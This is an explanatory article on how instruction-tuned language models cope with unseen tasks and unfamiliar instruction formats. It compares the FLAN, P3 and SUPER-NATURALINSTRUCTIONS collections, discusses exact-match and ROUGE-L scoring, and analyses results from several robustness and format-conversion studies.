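# How instruction-tuned language models handle new tasks and unfamiliar kinds of instruction

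## What is instruction tuning, and how do instructions differ in format and abstractness?

Instruction tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on many different tasks, where each training example consists of an instruction in ordinary words, an input, and the desired output. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, so if someone types "Is this review positive or negative?" under a film review, the model may answer or may start another review. After instruction tuning, the model usually answers, and it often does so even for tasks that were not in its training. A person can then describe a new task to the model without first collecting thousands of labelled examples.

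The instructions in any one training collection look alike because a limited group of people wrote them to one set of guidelines. One collection consists of paragraphs with worked examples, another of one-line questions. People who use the finished model follow no guidelines, and some type only three words. Whether the model still does the right thing depends on whether the short request only words the task differently or also leaves out information that the paragraph contained. These two cases are easy to confuse.

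### Instruction, input, output and loss

*SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as a model $M$ that satisfies $M(I_t, x) = y$ for every input $x$ and its correct output $y$ in a task $t$ with instruction $I_t$. In practice, the instruction and input form one piece of text, and the model generates the output from it.

The training is usually supervised fine-tuning, which means that the model learns to reproduce reference answers. Text reaches the model as tokens (words or pieces of words). If the reference answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss on one example is

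$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid I, x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token after the instruction, the input and the part of the answer that precedes it. Training adjusts the model so that this sum falls on average. The instruction enters only as something the answer depends on. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, make the same point about their own model, which trains on producing the answer and never on producing the input.

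This loss trains the model on the form of an answer as much as on its content. In textual entailment, for example, the model receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. One version of the task uses "1" for yes and "0" for no. Suppose the right answer is "0". If the model gives "0" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If it instead gives the word "no" a probability of 0.9 and "0" only 0.05, the loss is about 3.0, roughly thirteen times as large, even though "no" also answers the question correctly. The model has to get the right form from the instruction or from habits it picked up on other tasks.

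Training on instructions clearly helps a model with new tasks, beyond what it gains from practice on many tasks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained three versions of a 137-billion-parameter model: one on natural instructions, one on bare inputs and outputs, and one on inputs preceded only by the names of the task and dataset. They then gave all three natural instructions for four kinds of task that were absent from training. The version trained on instructions scored 55.2 on average, compared with 37.3 for the version trained on bare inputs and outputs and 46.6 for the one trained with names. It is a little odd that the names, which are barely instructions, recover about half of the difference.

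### The test on unseen tasks

Researchers test instruction tuning on tasks held out of training, but some define an unseen task more strictly than others. Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. They count a dataset as unseen only if the model has trained on nothing from any cluster it belongs to, so they had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested. When they tested natural language inference (which includes entailment), they also excluded paraphrase datasets from training because the two types of task are so similar.

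Webson and colleagues trained one main model and kept four tasks entirely out of its training: natural language inference, coreference resolution (working out who "she" refers to), sentence completion, and telling apart the senses of a word. They chose natural language inference partly because most people can do it without being taught.

Wang and colleagues set aside 154 tasks in twelve categories for testing, 119 of them in English. They also removed from training every task that came from the same source dataset as a test task. This leaves 757 training tasks for the English test. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, count 1,462 training tasks in the same collection, which is all 1,616 tasks minus the 154 test tasks. Their count includes tasks in other languages and tasks that share source data with the test tasks.

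Instruction tuning passes this test. The usual comparison was with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. With no worked examples in the prompt, Wei and colleagues' model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Webson and colleagues' model matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, though it was about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size.

But these researchers held out only tasks, not ways of writing instructions. In all three projects, the test instructions come from the same collection as the training instructions, so they have the same layout and about the same length. A model could therefore score high on unseen tasks and still respond poorly to an instruction that is only a keyword.

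When someone uses a model, the input, the task, the wording of the instruction or its format can be new. Suppose a model was trained to correct grammar from a paragraph of directions. Another faulty sentence is a new input, and a kind of task the model has never trained on is a new task. A rewording keeps the task and the level of detail but uses different words. For example, Gu and colleagues had graduate students rewrite the directions for grammar correction, and one version begins "You will see an erroneous English sentence". Replacing the paragraph with a single word changes the format. Several of these changes tend to happen together in real use, and they also do in some experiments. An experiment that changes the task and the format at once can't show which change caused a drop in performance.

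### Three early collections

Three collections from 2021 and 2022 supply most of the evidence about instruction format. They are old, but they are public, so anyone can check which instructions a model has trained on. Wang and colleagues complain that nobody outside OpenAI could do this for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model.

The first is FLAN, which Wei and colleagues built from their 62 datasets. They wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, and each training example used one chosen at random. Up to three of the ten reverse the task, so a sentiment dataset also yields requests to write a film review. The instructions are short, averaging 8.2 words by Wang and colleagues' count.

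The second is P3, the Public Pool of Prompts. *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool used to create it, in which a contributor writes a template with gaps and the program fills them from a dataset. P3 held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets when Webson and colleagues trained their model, T0, on part of it. The organisers wanted variety and told contributors to be open in their style. In early experiments, prompts that listed the valid answers tended to do better than those that did not, so the organisers encouraged contributors to list them in some of their prompts. They also required the reference answer to contain only the answer, without a lead-in such as "The answer is".

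The third, SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS, is much larger in tasks and quite different in manner. Its 88 contributors supplied 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, with a single instruction for each task. Every instruction has the same parts: a definition, some examples of correct output, some examples of wrong output, and an explanation for each example. Where a dataset's makers had already written directions for paid annotators, contributors were to reuse them. The definition alone averages 56.6 words. (In the smaller collection that preceded it, with 61 tasks, the average was 134.4.)

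Entailment appears in all three, which makes it a convenient specimen.

| Collection | Size | Average length of an instruction | How entailment appears | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 62 datasets, 620 templates | 8.2 words | One question after the passage: can we conclude that…? | yes, no |
| P3 | 177 datasets, 2,073 prompts | 24.8 words | One question with both sentences inside it: if this is true, is that also true? | yes, maybe, no |
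| SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS | 1,616 tasks, 1,616 instructions | 56.6 words, plus examples | A paragraph on when to give which digit, followed by right and wrong answers with explanations | 1, 0 |

The length in the last row covers only the definition, so the real difference in length is larger than the column shows. The differences in the last column matter at least as much, because the same judgement must be written as "no" in the first collection and as "0" in the third.

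### Levels of format, and who the instruction is for

*Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) sorts such collections into three levels, a scheme taken from earlier work. A task-level instruction defines the whole task and may add examples and explanations; SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS is the standard example. An instance-level instruction, used in FLAN and P3, is a short template wrapped around each input, sometimes as a sentence with a blank to fill. A keywords-level instruction, used in CrossFit, reduces the template to keywords, so the whole instruction for a summary can be "Summarize:" followed by the text. Liang and colleagues convert instructions between these formats and measure the effect.

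The scheme describes what is typical of a collection and fits single instructions less well. P3 counts as instance-level, yet it contains keyword instructions, such as "Summarize:" followed by a dialogue, or a news article followed only by "TL;DR:". Training on P3 therefore includes keyword instructions, among many other kinds.

Instructions can also be divided by audience. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) distinguishes instructions written for people from prompts written for models. Instructions for people come from crowdsourcing platforms, where a requester has to explain a job to a stranger, and they run to a paragraph with a title, a definition and a list of things to avoid. A prompt for a model is a brief phrase or a sentence with a blank, meant to turn the input into the kind of text that a pretrained model can already continue. Gu and colleagues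 use this contrast in an experiment, training on long human-oriented instructions and testing on prompts that average 10.75 words.

The contrast is useful, but an instruction's intended audience does not always predict its length or how much it specifies. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of prompts in software projects, includes a developer's prompt for finding a dataset on the web. The prompt supplies a query and a list of search results, restricts the choice to reputable websites, and ends by requiring that the answer contain "the url link only". Although it was written for a model, it fixes the form of the answer more tightly than many instructions written for people do. The definition of grammar correction in SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS, for example, has 22 words and requires little beyond "a corrected form of the input sentence".

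### One task in three versions

Here is grammar correction at the three levels. The long version follows the task in SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS, in other words but with its examples.

| Version | Instruction | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph with examples | You will get one English sentence that contains mistakes. Write the whole sentence again with the mistakes corrected. Right: "The car's wheel are loose." becomes "The car's wheel is loose." Wrong: "This way is the way to go." becomes "This way may be the way to go." The repeated "way" is still there. | Whether spelling and punctuation count; how freely one may rephrase; what to do with a sentence that has no mistakes |
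| One sentence | Correct the grammar of this sentence. | All of that, and also whether clumsy repetition is a mistake, and whether an explanation should accompany the answer |
| Keyword | Grammar: | All of that, and also what to do: correct the sentence, judge it, or explain the rule. If the job is to judge, the labels are missing too |

The second version loses less information than the difference in length suggests. Most people would give the same answer for the sentence about the wheel with either version. The second version mainly leaves out an edge case, which is that repetition counts as an error. Only the wrong example shows this, and nobody would infer it from the word "grammar".

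Reducing the instruction to a keyword is a different kind of change, because the keyword no longer states the action. FLAN includes a dataset on linguistic acceptability, where the answer is a verdict on the sentence, so a model trained on it might reasonably answer "Grammar:" with a verdict instead of a correction. The keyword also leaves out the set of labels. A correction task needs none, but a reader who gets two sentences and the word "Entailment:" may understand the task completely and still have no way to know that the expected answer is "0".

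Even the paragraph leaves out things the score depends on. One test sentence contains "preson" and "somethnig", and the reference answer corrects both, although neither the definition nor the two examples mention spelling. The reference answer replaces a comma with "because", which is closer to editing than to correcting grammar. It also keeps a stray space in "it 's", presumably because the source data had one.

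A short instruction may differ from a long one only in style, or it may also carry less information. Most of the later evidence depends on this distinction. One way to make it exact is to let $A(I, x)$ be the set of outputs a competent person would accept for the input $x$ under the instruction $I$. The two instructions differ only in style if they give the same set, and the short one carries less information if it gives a larger set. A request is underspecified when it leaves open a choice on which the correct answer depends.

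Liang and colleagues print pairs of short and long instructions that they use as patterns for conversion. In some cases the long version only adds words, and in others it adds information. The long version of "Translate to Spanish" explains over two sentences that the input is in English and that the job is to translate it, which adds nothing because the input is visibly in English. Another short instruction asks for a sentence to be labeled positive or negative. Its long version refers to good and bad reviews and adds that neutral reviews count as good, which is a new rule and arguably introduces new labels as well. A model that did better with this long version might be better at reading paragraphs, or it might just have learned how to classify neutral reviews.

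This distinction affects how we should interpret a wrong answer. If the short instruction differs only in style, it still contains everything the model needs, so a wrong answer means the model failed to understand it. But if information is missing, no model can reliably produce the reference answer, however well it understands the instruction. It can guess the most common interpretation or ask for clarification. A low score is then due to the request at least as much as to the model.

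Training data can also pair different instructions with the same answer. For one set of news articles, P3 contains the template "Summarise the article:", another for the main points in two or three sentences, and a third for points to which the stock market could react. A person would see these as three different tasks, but P3 uses the same list of highlights as the reference answer to all of them. The answers don't depend on the extra information in the longer templates.

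Length, specificity and abstractness are related but distinct. Length is the number of words. Specificity is how many of the relevant choices an informed reader can settle from the instruction. Abstractness, which Gu and colleagues call "abstractiveness", is how little of the task the instruction spells out. Longer instructions tend to be more specific and less abstract, but there are exceptions. "TL;DR:" spells out nothing, so it is about as abstract as an instruction can be, yet it is specific enough to tell a reader that a very short summary should follow, though only if the reader knows the convention. A long instruction can also add little specificity. One student rewrite in Gu and colleagues' data is a 34-word request for a grammatically correct sentence. Apart from the remark that the errors are small and grammatical, it specifies almost nothing that "Correct the grammar of this sentence"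 would not.

### Exact match and ROUGE-L

Two automatic scores appear throughout this literature, and both compare the model's answer with a reference. Exact match gives one point if the answer matches the reference word for word, and zero otherwise. If the reference is "0" and the model writes "no", it scores zero, even if its judgement is sound. Wang and colleagues include a similar case among their examples of wrong answers, where the model must pick "A" or "B" and "(A)" is marked as an error because of the brackets. Some scoring programs strip punctuation before comparing, so they would accept "(A)" but still reject "no".

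ROUGE-L is more lenient. Chin-Yew Lin introduced the ROUGE family in 2004 for scoring summaries. The L version finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divide the length of that series by the number of words in the answer and you have precision; divide it by the number of words in the reference and you have recall. The score is usually the harmonic mean of the two:

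$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Take the reference "The car's wheel is loose." and four possible answers:

| Answer | Is it right? | Exact match | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's wheel is loose. | yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| The car's wheel are loose. | no, this is the uncorrected input | 0 | 0.80 |
| The corrected sentence is: The car's wheel is loose. | yes, with a lead-in | 0 | 0.71 |
| The car's wheels are loose. | yes, with another correction | 0 | 0.60 |

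The model that made no changes scores higher than two models that did the task. If the scoring program removed plural endings before counting, the last answer would tie with the second. Wang and colleagues warn that copying the input can earn a high ROUGE-L score on rewriting and error correction. Given only the task definition, the three-billion-parameter model in Gu and colleagues' study scored 83.1 on grammar correction and 31.6 on turning data into text, but since copying can score well on grammar correction, the 83.1 is weak evidence of how much the model corrected.

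ROUGE-L is a better overall measure than these examples suggest. Across several systems, Wang and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.998 with human judgement and, on classification tasks, 0.970 with accuracy. These correlations are based on averages over many tasks, so ROUGE-L can still mislead on a single task or when a model consistently answers in the wrong form. On one-word answers it is as strict as exact match, since "no" and "0" have no word in common. Wang and colleagues use exact match for six of their twelve test categories, including entailment, and ROUGE-L for the other six, such as title generation and grammar correction. They use ROUGE-L throughout for the overall result.

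One scoring method hides errors of form altogether. For tasks with a fixed set of options, Webson and colleagues compute the probability that the model gives to each permitted answer and take the highest, so the model doesn't write anything. If the permitted answers are "yes" and "no", a model that would have written "0", or a paragraph of explanation, can still get full marks. Wei and colleagues saw a different weakness in this method. If there are many ways to say yes, the probability of the plain word "yes" may come out too low, so they listed the options at the end of the prompt to show the model which labels to use. Wang and colleagues let the model write freely and compare its output with the reference, which they consider the more realistic test. A model that is confused about what form its answer should take could therefore score well under the first method and badly under the last.

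## What happens when a model trained on long instructions is given short ones?

A model trained only on long instructions can fail at very simple tasks when the instruction is short. Gu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 1,462 tasks with paragraph-length instructions. When they then gave it short prompts, it produced the right plural for fewer than 1% of English nouns. They also tested damaged instructions and instructions reworded by people. As far as they knew, theirs was the first systematic study of how such a model performs when the instructions for new tasks vary. The very low scores came from the short prompts, and that experiment is the hardest of the three to interpret.

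### Short prompts for 24 simple tasks

Gu and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, a pretrained language model, on the long instructions of SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS. They then tested both on DiversePrompt, a set of 24 tasks whose prompts are about a fifth as long.

Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) originally assembled the 24 tasks in *Instruction Induction* to test whether a model could write the instruction that connects five inputs to their outputs. Most of the tasks are simple, such as extracting the first letter of a word, making a noun plural, adding two numbers, translating a single word, or turning an active sentence into a passive one. A few are harder, such as rating the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. A typical instruction is "Write a word that means the opposite of the input word."

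The middle columns of this table show Gu and colleagues' scores on four of the tasks. The last column comes from Honovich and colleagues, who checked that the tasks were feasible by giving the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT five solved examples and no instruction.

| Task | T5, 3 billion | T5, 11 billion | InstructGPT, examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular to plural | 0.8 | 55.0 | 99 |
| First letter of a word | 1.0 | 46.0 | 98 |
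| English to German | 9.5 | 10.1 | 85 |
| Active to passive | 60.3 | 94.4 | 100 |

The smaller model does badly on three of the four tasks but gets most of the passives right, so it can still handle some short prompts. The larger model gains 54 points on plurals and 45 on first letters but almost nothing on German, so what limits these models differs from task to task. Scores also varied between prompts for the same task, so a person who types just one may do noticeably better or worse than the task's overall figure.

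### Damaged and reworded instructions

Gu and colleagues deliberately damaged the instructions for new tasks and tested the model with and without demonstrations in the prompt. In the most extreme case, they replaced the correct instruction with a random one. The model mostly did better with the random instruction and correct demonstrations than with the correct instruction alone.

This sounds absurd, but results on the same collection make it less surprising. Wang and colleagues trained a T5 model with three billion parameters on definitions followed by two examples, and then removed one or the other at test time. These are ROUGE-L scores, averaged over the 119 English test tasks:

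| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| Definition and two examples | 54.3 |
| Two examples, no definition | 49.0 |
| Definition, no examples | 42.1 |

Removing the definition lowers the score by 5.3 points, and removing the examples lowers it by 12.2. Many of the test tasks require answers in a fixed form, such as a digit or a letter, and an example shows that form. A model that sees "0" after one pair of sentences and "1" after another has most of what it needs for entailment, even if the definition above them is about something else. The definition still helps, since the model does best with both. But when examples are present, a good score is weak evidence that the model has used the definition.

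The same caution applies to the rewordings, because Gu and colleagues tested the student-written versions only with demonstrations in the prompt. A demonstration can clarify whatever a clumsy rewrite leaves unclear, so this experiment measures how well a model handles new wording with that help. It can't show how much new wording lowers performance when someone types only an instruction, which later work on other model families has measured more directly.

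DiversePrompt is closer to that person's situation because its prompts come without demonstrations. This makes the experiment more realistic, but it also makes the cause of the low scores harder to identify, because a model that goes from a paragraph with examples to a single line without any is affected by both the shorter instruction and the missing examples.

### Other reasons for the low scores

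DiversePrompt also uses a different set of 24 tasks, so the low scores could come from the tasks, the shorter prompts, the missing demonstrations, or some mixture. An experiment to isolate the effect of instruction length would give the same model the same tasks twice, once with a paragraph of instructions and once with a single line.

Gu and colleagues make a weak comparison between title generation, which the model performs from a long instruction, and translation, which it performs from a short prompt. If writing a title is at least as hard as translating a word, a better score on titles suggests that the short prompt lowers the translation score.

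Titles are normally scored with ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit, whereas a translated word is either right or wrong. A title also mostly reuses words from the English input, while a German word has to come from what the model learned in pretraining. T5's score on German barely changes between 3 and 11 billion parameters, which would make sense if the model didn't know many German words.

Some of the 24 tasks were hard for any model of that period. In Honovich and colleagues' check, InstructGPT scored 34 on giving the second letter of a word, 15 on sentence similarity and 12 on synonyms, even with five solved examples. A low score on one of these tasks with a short prompt is therefore weak evidence against the prompt. In spelling tasks, a model that receives "cat" as a single token isn't given its individual letters, which could partly explain the 1.0 for first letters.

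Short instructions contain enough information for a capable model. Honovich and colleagues gave InstructGPT short, human-written instructions without examples, and it averaged 66.4 across 24 tasks. But short instructions can mislead. For the antonym task, 60% of the instructions that InstructGPT wrote were "Reverse the input", and when the same model followed them, it reversed the letters instead of giving an antonym.

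Results also depend on how answers are scored. Honovich and colleagues accept any of several listed translations of a word. For the task on word meanings they accept "same", "yes" or "true", and for the similarity task they accept the number, its verbal label or both. Exact match against a single reference would reject most of these answers. If the only reference for "car" is "Auto", a model that answers "Wagen" scores zero for a good translation.

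Most of these objections don't apply to plurals. The prompt states the whole task, "cats" is the only right answer for "cat", and any model trained on English text has been exposed to many plurals. An answer with a lead-in such as "The plural is" would be marked wrong, but SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS is skewed towards short answers, so a model trained on it is unlikely to add one. The score of 0.8 is therefore the best evidence in the experiment that the smaller model failed to follow a short prompt even though it had the knowledge to do so.

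T5 could have earned its good score on passives without understanding the prompt. When Honovich and colleagues gave InstructGPT, a different model, the line "The friend wrote the following output:", it often turned the input sentence into the passive, although the line doesn't mention the passive. The inputs are bare sentences such as "The artist introduced the scientist", and there may not be much else to do with them.

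Training on well over a thousand tasks with long instructions did not make these two models reliable on short ones, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the length or style of the prompt.

### The same tasks with a label in place of the definition

Wang and colleagues ran something closer to the clean experiment, though they had a different purpose. They trained ten versions of the three-billion-parameter model, each on a different combination of instruction parts, and tested every version on all ten combinations. The test tasks stayed the same throughout. The shortest instruction was a label made up of the name of the dataset and the category of the task. Four of the hundred results bear directly on the change from long to short:

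| Trained on | Tested on labels | Tested on definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 21.2 | 33.3 |
| Definitions | 17.3 | 45.0 |

The model trained on definitions scores 45.0 when given definitions but 17.3 when given only a label, a loss of 27.7 points. Most of that loss occurs because a label contains too little information. Training on labels instead raises the score with labels to 21.2, recovering only 3.9 points, about a seventh of the loss. A mismatch between training and use can't explain the remaining 23.8 points, because that gap is between two models that each get the kind of instruction they trained on. Copying the input unchanged scores 14.2 on these tasks, so neither model gets much out of a label.

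In the top row, the model trained on labels does better on definitions than on labels, even though it has never seen definitions. Having the task explained helped it more than having a familiar kind of instruction.

Most of the loss from removing demonstrations also comes from what the prompt no longer contains. A model trained on definitions with two examples drops 12.2 points, to 42.1, when it is given only definitions. A model trained on definitions alone scores 45.0 on the same prompts, only 2.9 points higher.

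These results don't apply directly to DiversePrompt. A person often couldn't do a task given only a dataset name and a category. A DiversePrompt instruction such as "Convert the input word to its plural form" leaves out nothing important, so unfamiliarity with short prompts could account for a much larger share of a failure. Converting instructions between formats at test time, as Liang and colleagues do, measures that share more directly.

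There is also some evidence from the opposite case, in which a model trained on short instructions is given long ones. T0, trained on the shorter templates of P3, scored 32.3 when Wang and colleagues gave it definitions with two examples. An untuned T5 of the same size scored 30.2, and Wang and colleagues' own 11-billion-parameter model scored 62.0. They suspect T0 did so poorly because its training prompts were written in a very different style. That is plausible, but T0 also trained on far fewer tasks, so the comparison has much the same weakness as the one between titles and translation.

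### A 2026 test with audio models

*A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar change in models that take a recording as well as text. The models have to describe how someone speaks, and the instruction specifies which aspects to cover: pitch, accent and pace; emotion; or the impression on a listener.

They further trained SALMONN, an existing audio-language model, on about 2,700 hours of speech. They trained one version on a single kind of caption and another on six kinds, with roughly 300 different prompts per kind. Most of the training instructions are what they call narrative directives, which are full sentences such as a request to describe the speaker's vocal identity by combining pitch, accent, gender and timbre. The loss is the same as for text models, with the recording as an additional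 input.

For the test they wrote 36 new instructions and paired each with 32 recordings, two from each of 16 speakers with varied accents. That gives 1,152 answers per system. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer followed its instruction. Chandra and colleagues then sorted the instructions into five groups by the form of answer they require:

| System | Minimal imperative | Narrative | Persona | Key-value | Tags or list |
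|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 6.39 | 7.26 | 7.47 | 3.34 | 4.12 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 4.85 | 6.23 | 7.41 | 6.30 | 7.31 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 3.46 | 5.43 | 5.82 | 7.68 | 7.30 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 5.84 | 7.27 | 6.96 | 4.00 | 5.63 |
| MERaLiON-AudioLLM | 5.15 | 4.50 | 5.79 | 6.91 | 5.70 |
| MOSS-Audio | 8.39 | 8.00 | 8.33 | 8.57 | 8.34 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.89 | 7.08 | 7.72 | 8.89 | 9.07 |
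| Audio-Flamingo-Next | 6.38 | 6.69 | 7.06 | 7.62 | 7.52 |
| SALMONN before further training | 6.90 | 6.30 | 7.67 | 7.86 | 7.45 |
| SALMONN, one kind of caption | 5.35 | 6.57 | 7.14 | 7.77 | 7.52 |
| SALMONN, six kinds of caption | 6.67 | 6.69 | 7.68 | 7.85 | 8.28 |

The last three rows show one model before and after training on known instructions. Training on a single kind of caption lowered the score on minimal imperatives from 6.90 to 5.35. It slightly raised the score on narrative instructions and left the scores on the two structured formats almost unchanged, so the model didn't get worse at following instructions in general. With six kinds of caption, the score on minimal imperatives fell only to 6.67.

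Both versions improved on instructions like those used in training. The original SALMONN scored 7.50, the version with one kind of caption 7.98, and the version with six kinds 8.62. Tests that used only those instructions would not have shown the loss on terse requests.

The other eight systems are harder to use as evidence because Chandra and colleagues did not train them and so did not control which instructions they learned from. Five of the eight score lower on minimal imperatives than on narrative instructions, and three score higher. MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni do well in every column. Difficulty with terse instructions is evidently not common to all audio models in 2026.

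"Short" is also a loose description of the 36 instructions. The shortest have about nine or ten words, and one of the longest has 37, more than some of the training instructions. Many include requirements that never appeared in training, such as a sentence of exactly 18 words, a block of structured data with fixed field names, or a description that avoids four listed words, so the format and the task change together, as they do in DiversePrompt. Each group also has only 4 to 13 instructions, so one unusually hard instruction can shift the group's average.

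The scoring has the opposite weakness to exact match, because an answer in the right form can score well even if it describes the wrong voice. The judge receives the instruction and the answer but not the recording. When Chandra and colleagues reversed facts such as the speaker's gender in the captions, the score for following instructions barely fell. The judge did give low scores to captions that merely repeated the instruction, which averaged 2.59, compared with about 9 for the reference captions. A study with 13 listeners supported the judges' ratings of how well captions match the speech, but it did not check the ratings for following instructions, which come from one judge and one run.

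One detail of the training may also make the loss look smaller than it was. Chandra and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights $W$ alone and trains a small correction to them:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are small trained matrices, $r$ is their rank and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. They trained with $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 32$, then lowered $\alpha$ to 16 for use to reduce overfitting to the training tasks. This halves the factor multiplying the correction from 4 to 2. At full strength, the version trained on one kind of caption might have done even worse on minimal imperatives.

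The comparison between one and six kinds of caption is also confounded, because the two versions differ in the captions they learned from as well as in the variety of instructions. Chandra and colleagues trained a third version on only the overall summaries from the newer captions, which would help separate these effects, but the breakdown by format doesn't include it.

A related test suggests that length may be the wrong thing to focus on. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) varies the length of prompts given to existing models, without controlling how they were trained, and scores compliance with explicit requirements separately from the accuracy of the content. The models violated the requirements most at a medium length of about 27 words, and less with the shortest prompts. If difficulty simply grew as prompts got shorter, the shortest prompts would have caused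 the most violations.

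## How much of the loss comes from the format itself?

One can measure how much an unfamiliar format lowers performance by rewriting only the prompts and keeping the model and tasks fixed. When Liang and colleagues did this, average exact match rose from 4.6 to 36.3. A cruder procedure, which added worked examples and could leave the definition blank, reached 34.3, so most of the rise may have little to do with how the instruction is written.

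### Rewriting the test prompts

Liang and colleagues call their method Unified Instruction Tuning. They trained a three-billion-parameter T5 on SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS, with a definition and correct worked examples in each prompt. They then tested it on prompts from DiversePrompt, FLAN, CrossFit and PromptSource (the source of P3), using only tasks absent from training.

The model received each test task in three versions. One was the original prompt. For another, simple rules moved whatever fitted into the slots of the training format and left the other slots empty. A FLAN prompt, for instance, got a blank definition and some solved examples picked at random from FLAN's training data. For the last version, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rewrote the prompt in the training format. It worked from a few pairs that Liang and colleagues had chosen by hand, each giving one task in both formats:

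$$t_{new} = \mathrm{LLM}(s_{new}, [s_1, t_1], \dots, [s_k, t_k])$$

Here $s$ is a task in its original format, $t$ is the same task in the training format, and $k$ is the number of pairs. These are the exact-match scores:

| Test prompts from | Original | Simple rules | GPT-3.5 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiversePrompt | 0.1 | 34.7 | 34.2 |
| FLAN | 11.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |
| CrossFit | 0.2 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
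| PromptSource | 6.6 | 27.3 | 29.2 |
| Average | 4.6 | 34.3 | 36.3 |

The simple rules account for 29.7 of the 31.7 points gained, or 94%. Their share of the ROUGE-L gain is the same, with the average rising from 10.8 to 44.6 with the rules and to 46.6 with the rewritten definitions. On DiversePrompt, the rewritten definitions scored slightly lower on exact match than the rules.

One sample from CrossFit illustrates why the original prompts did so badly. The task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, but the instruction field is empty. A person given only the review wouldn't know what to do with it either. One solved example shows both the task and the form of the answer, so the jump from 0.2 to 43.7 is largely to be expected from adding the missing information.

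Liang and colleagues repeated the test with three other training formats, which added wrong examples, explanations, or both. GPT-3.5's rewrites beat the simple rules in all three, by 2.4 to 3.6 points on average. That makes the advantage more believable, although it is small compared with other variation in the results. For example, the original PromptSource prompts scored from 5.3 to 19.2, depending on which parts the training prompts contained. What appears to be the same condition, PromptSource prompts rewritten with wrong examples included, scores 32.4 in one of the paper's tables and 30.8 in another.

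### Format or worked examples?

A prompt can include a full definition, worked examples, both, or neither. Liang and colleagues tested three of these four combinations. They did not test a rewritten definition without examples, which would have shown how well the definition works on its own.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on definitions and two examples, then varied which parts of the instruction it received. With only a task label, it has a ROUGE-L score of 12.4. Giving it the two examples instead raises the score by 36.6 points, and adding the definition raises it by another 5.3. In the other order, the definition raises the score by 29.7 points and the examples by another 12.2. Whichever comes first accounts for most of the gain, because the two give the model much of the same information.

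Liang and colleagues in effect added the examples before the definition, so the 94% probably overstates how much the examples matter relative to the definition. In Wang and colleagues' figures, the examples account for 24.4 points and the definition for 17.5, averaged over the two orders in which they can be added.

Neither figure isolates format, because adding a definition or an example also adds information. To isolate format, one has to give the same prompt to models that trained on different formats. Wang and colleagues' results allow this too:

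| Trained on | Tested on definition | Tested on two examples | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The models in each column get identical prompts, so any difference between their scores comes from training. When given a definition, a model that trained only on examples scores 22.4, which is 22.6 points less than the model that trained on definitions. When given examples, the model that trained on definitions scores 12.9 points less than the one that trained on examples. The model that trained on both loses only 2.9 points when the examples are missing and 0.3 when the definition is missing. An unfamiliar format can therefore lower the score by almost nothing or by half, depending on whether the model has had practice with the part of the prompt that remains.

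In the top row, adding two examples to the definition raises the definition-trained model's score by only 1.4 points, compared with 12.2 for the model trained on both. Examples help mainly if the model has learned to use them. Liang and colleagues' model had trained with examples in every prompt, so the simple rules gave it missing information in a form it had already learned to use. Some of their 29.7 points therefore comes from the format, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the added information.

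### What the rewriting changes

Liang and colleagues also ran the conversion in the opposite direction, training on FLAN and testing on prompts from SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS. Exact match was 18.4 with the simple rules and 29.3 with GPT-3.5's rewrites. The gain was 10.9 points, compared with about 2 in the original direction.

FLAN's format has no slot for worked examples, so they can't explain this gain. The rewriting can also keep most of the content. One original instruction is a paragraph explaining that a dialogue contains clues to the speakers' names and that a question about a name will follow. GPT-3.5 turned it into a single sentence after the dialogue, asking for the name of one of the speakers. The gain is the paper's best evidence that familiar wording helps by itself, but it is not conclusive. The comparison is with the simple rules, which could easily lose information when they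 mechanically convert a paragraph into a one-line template.

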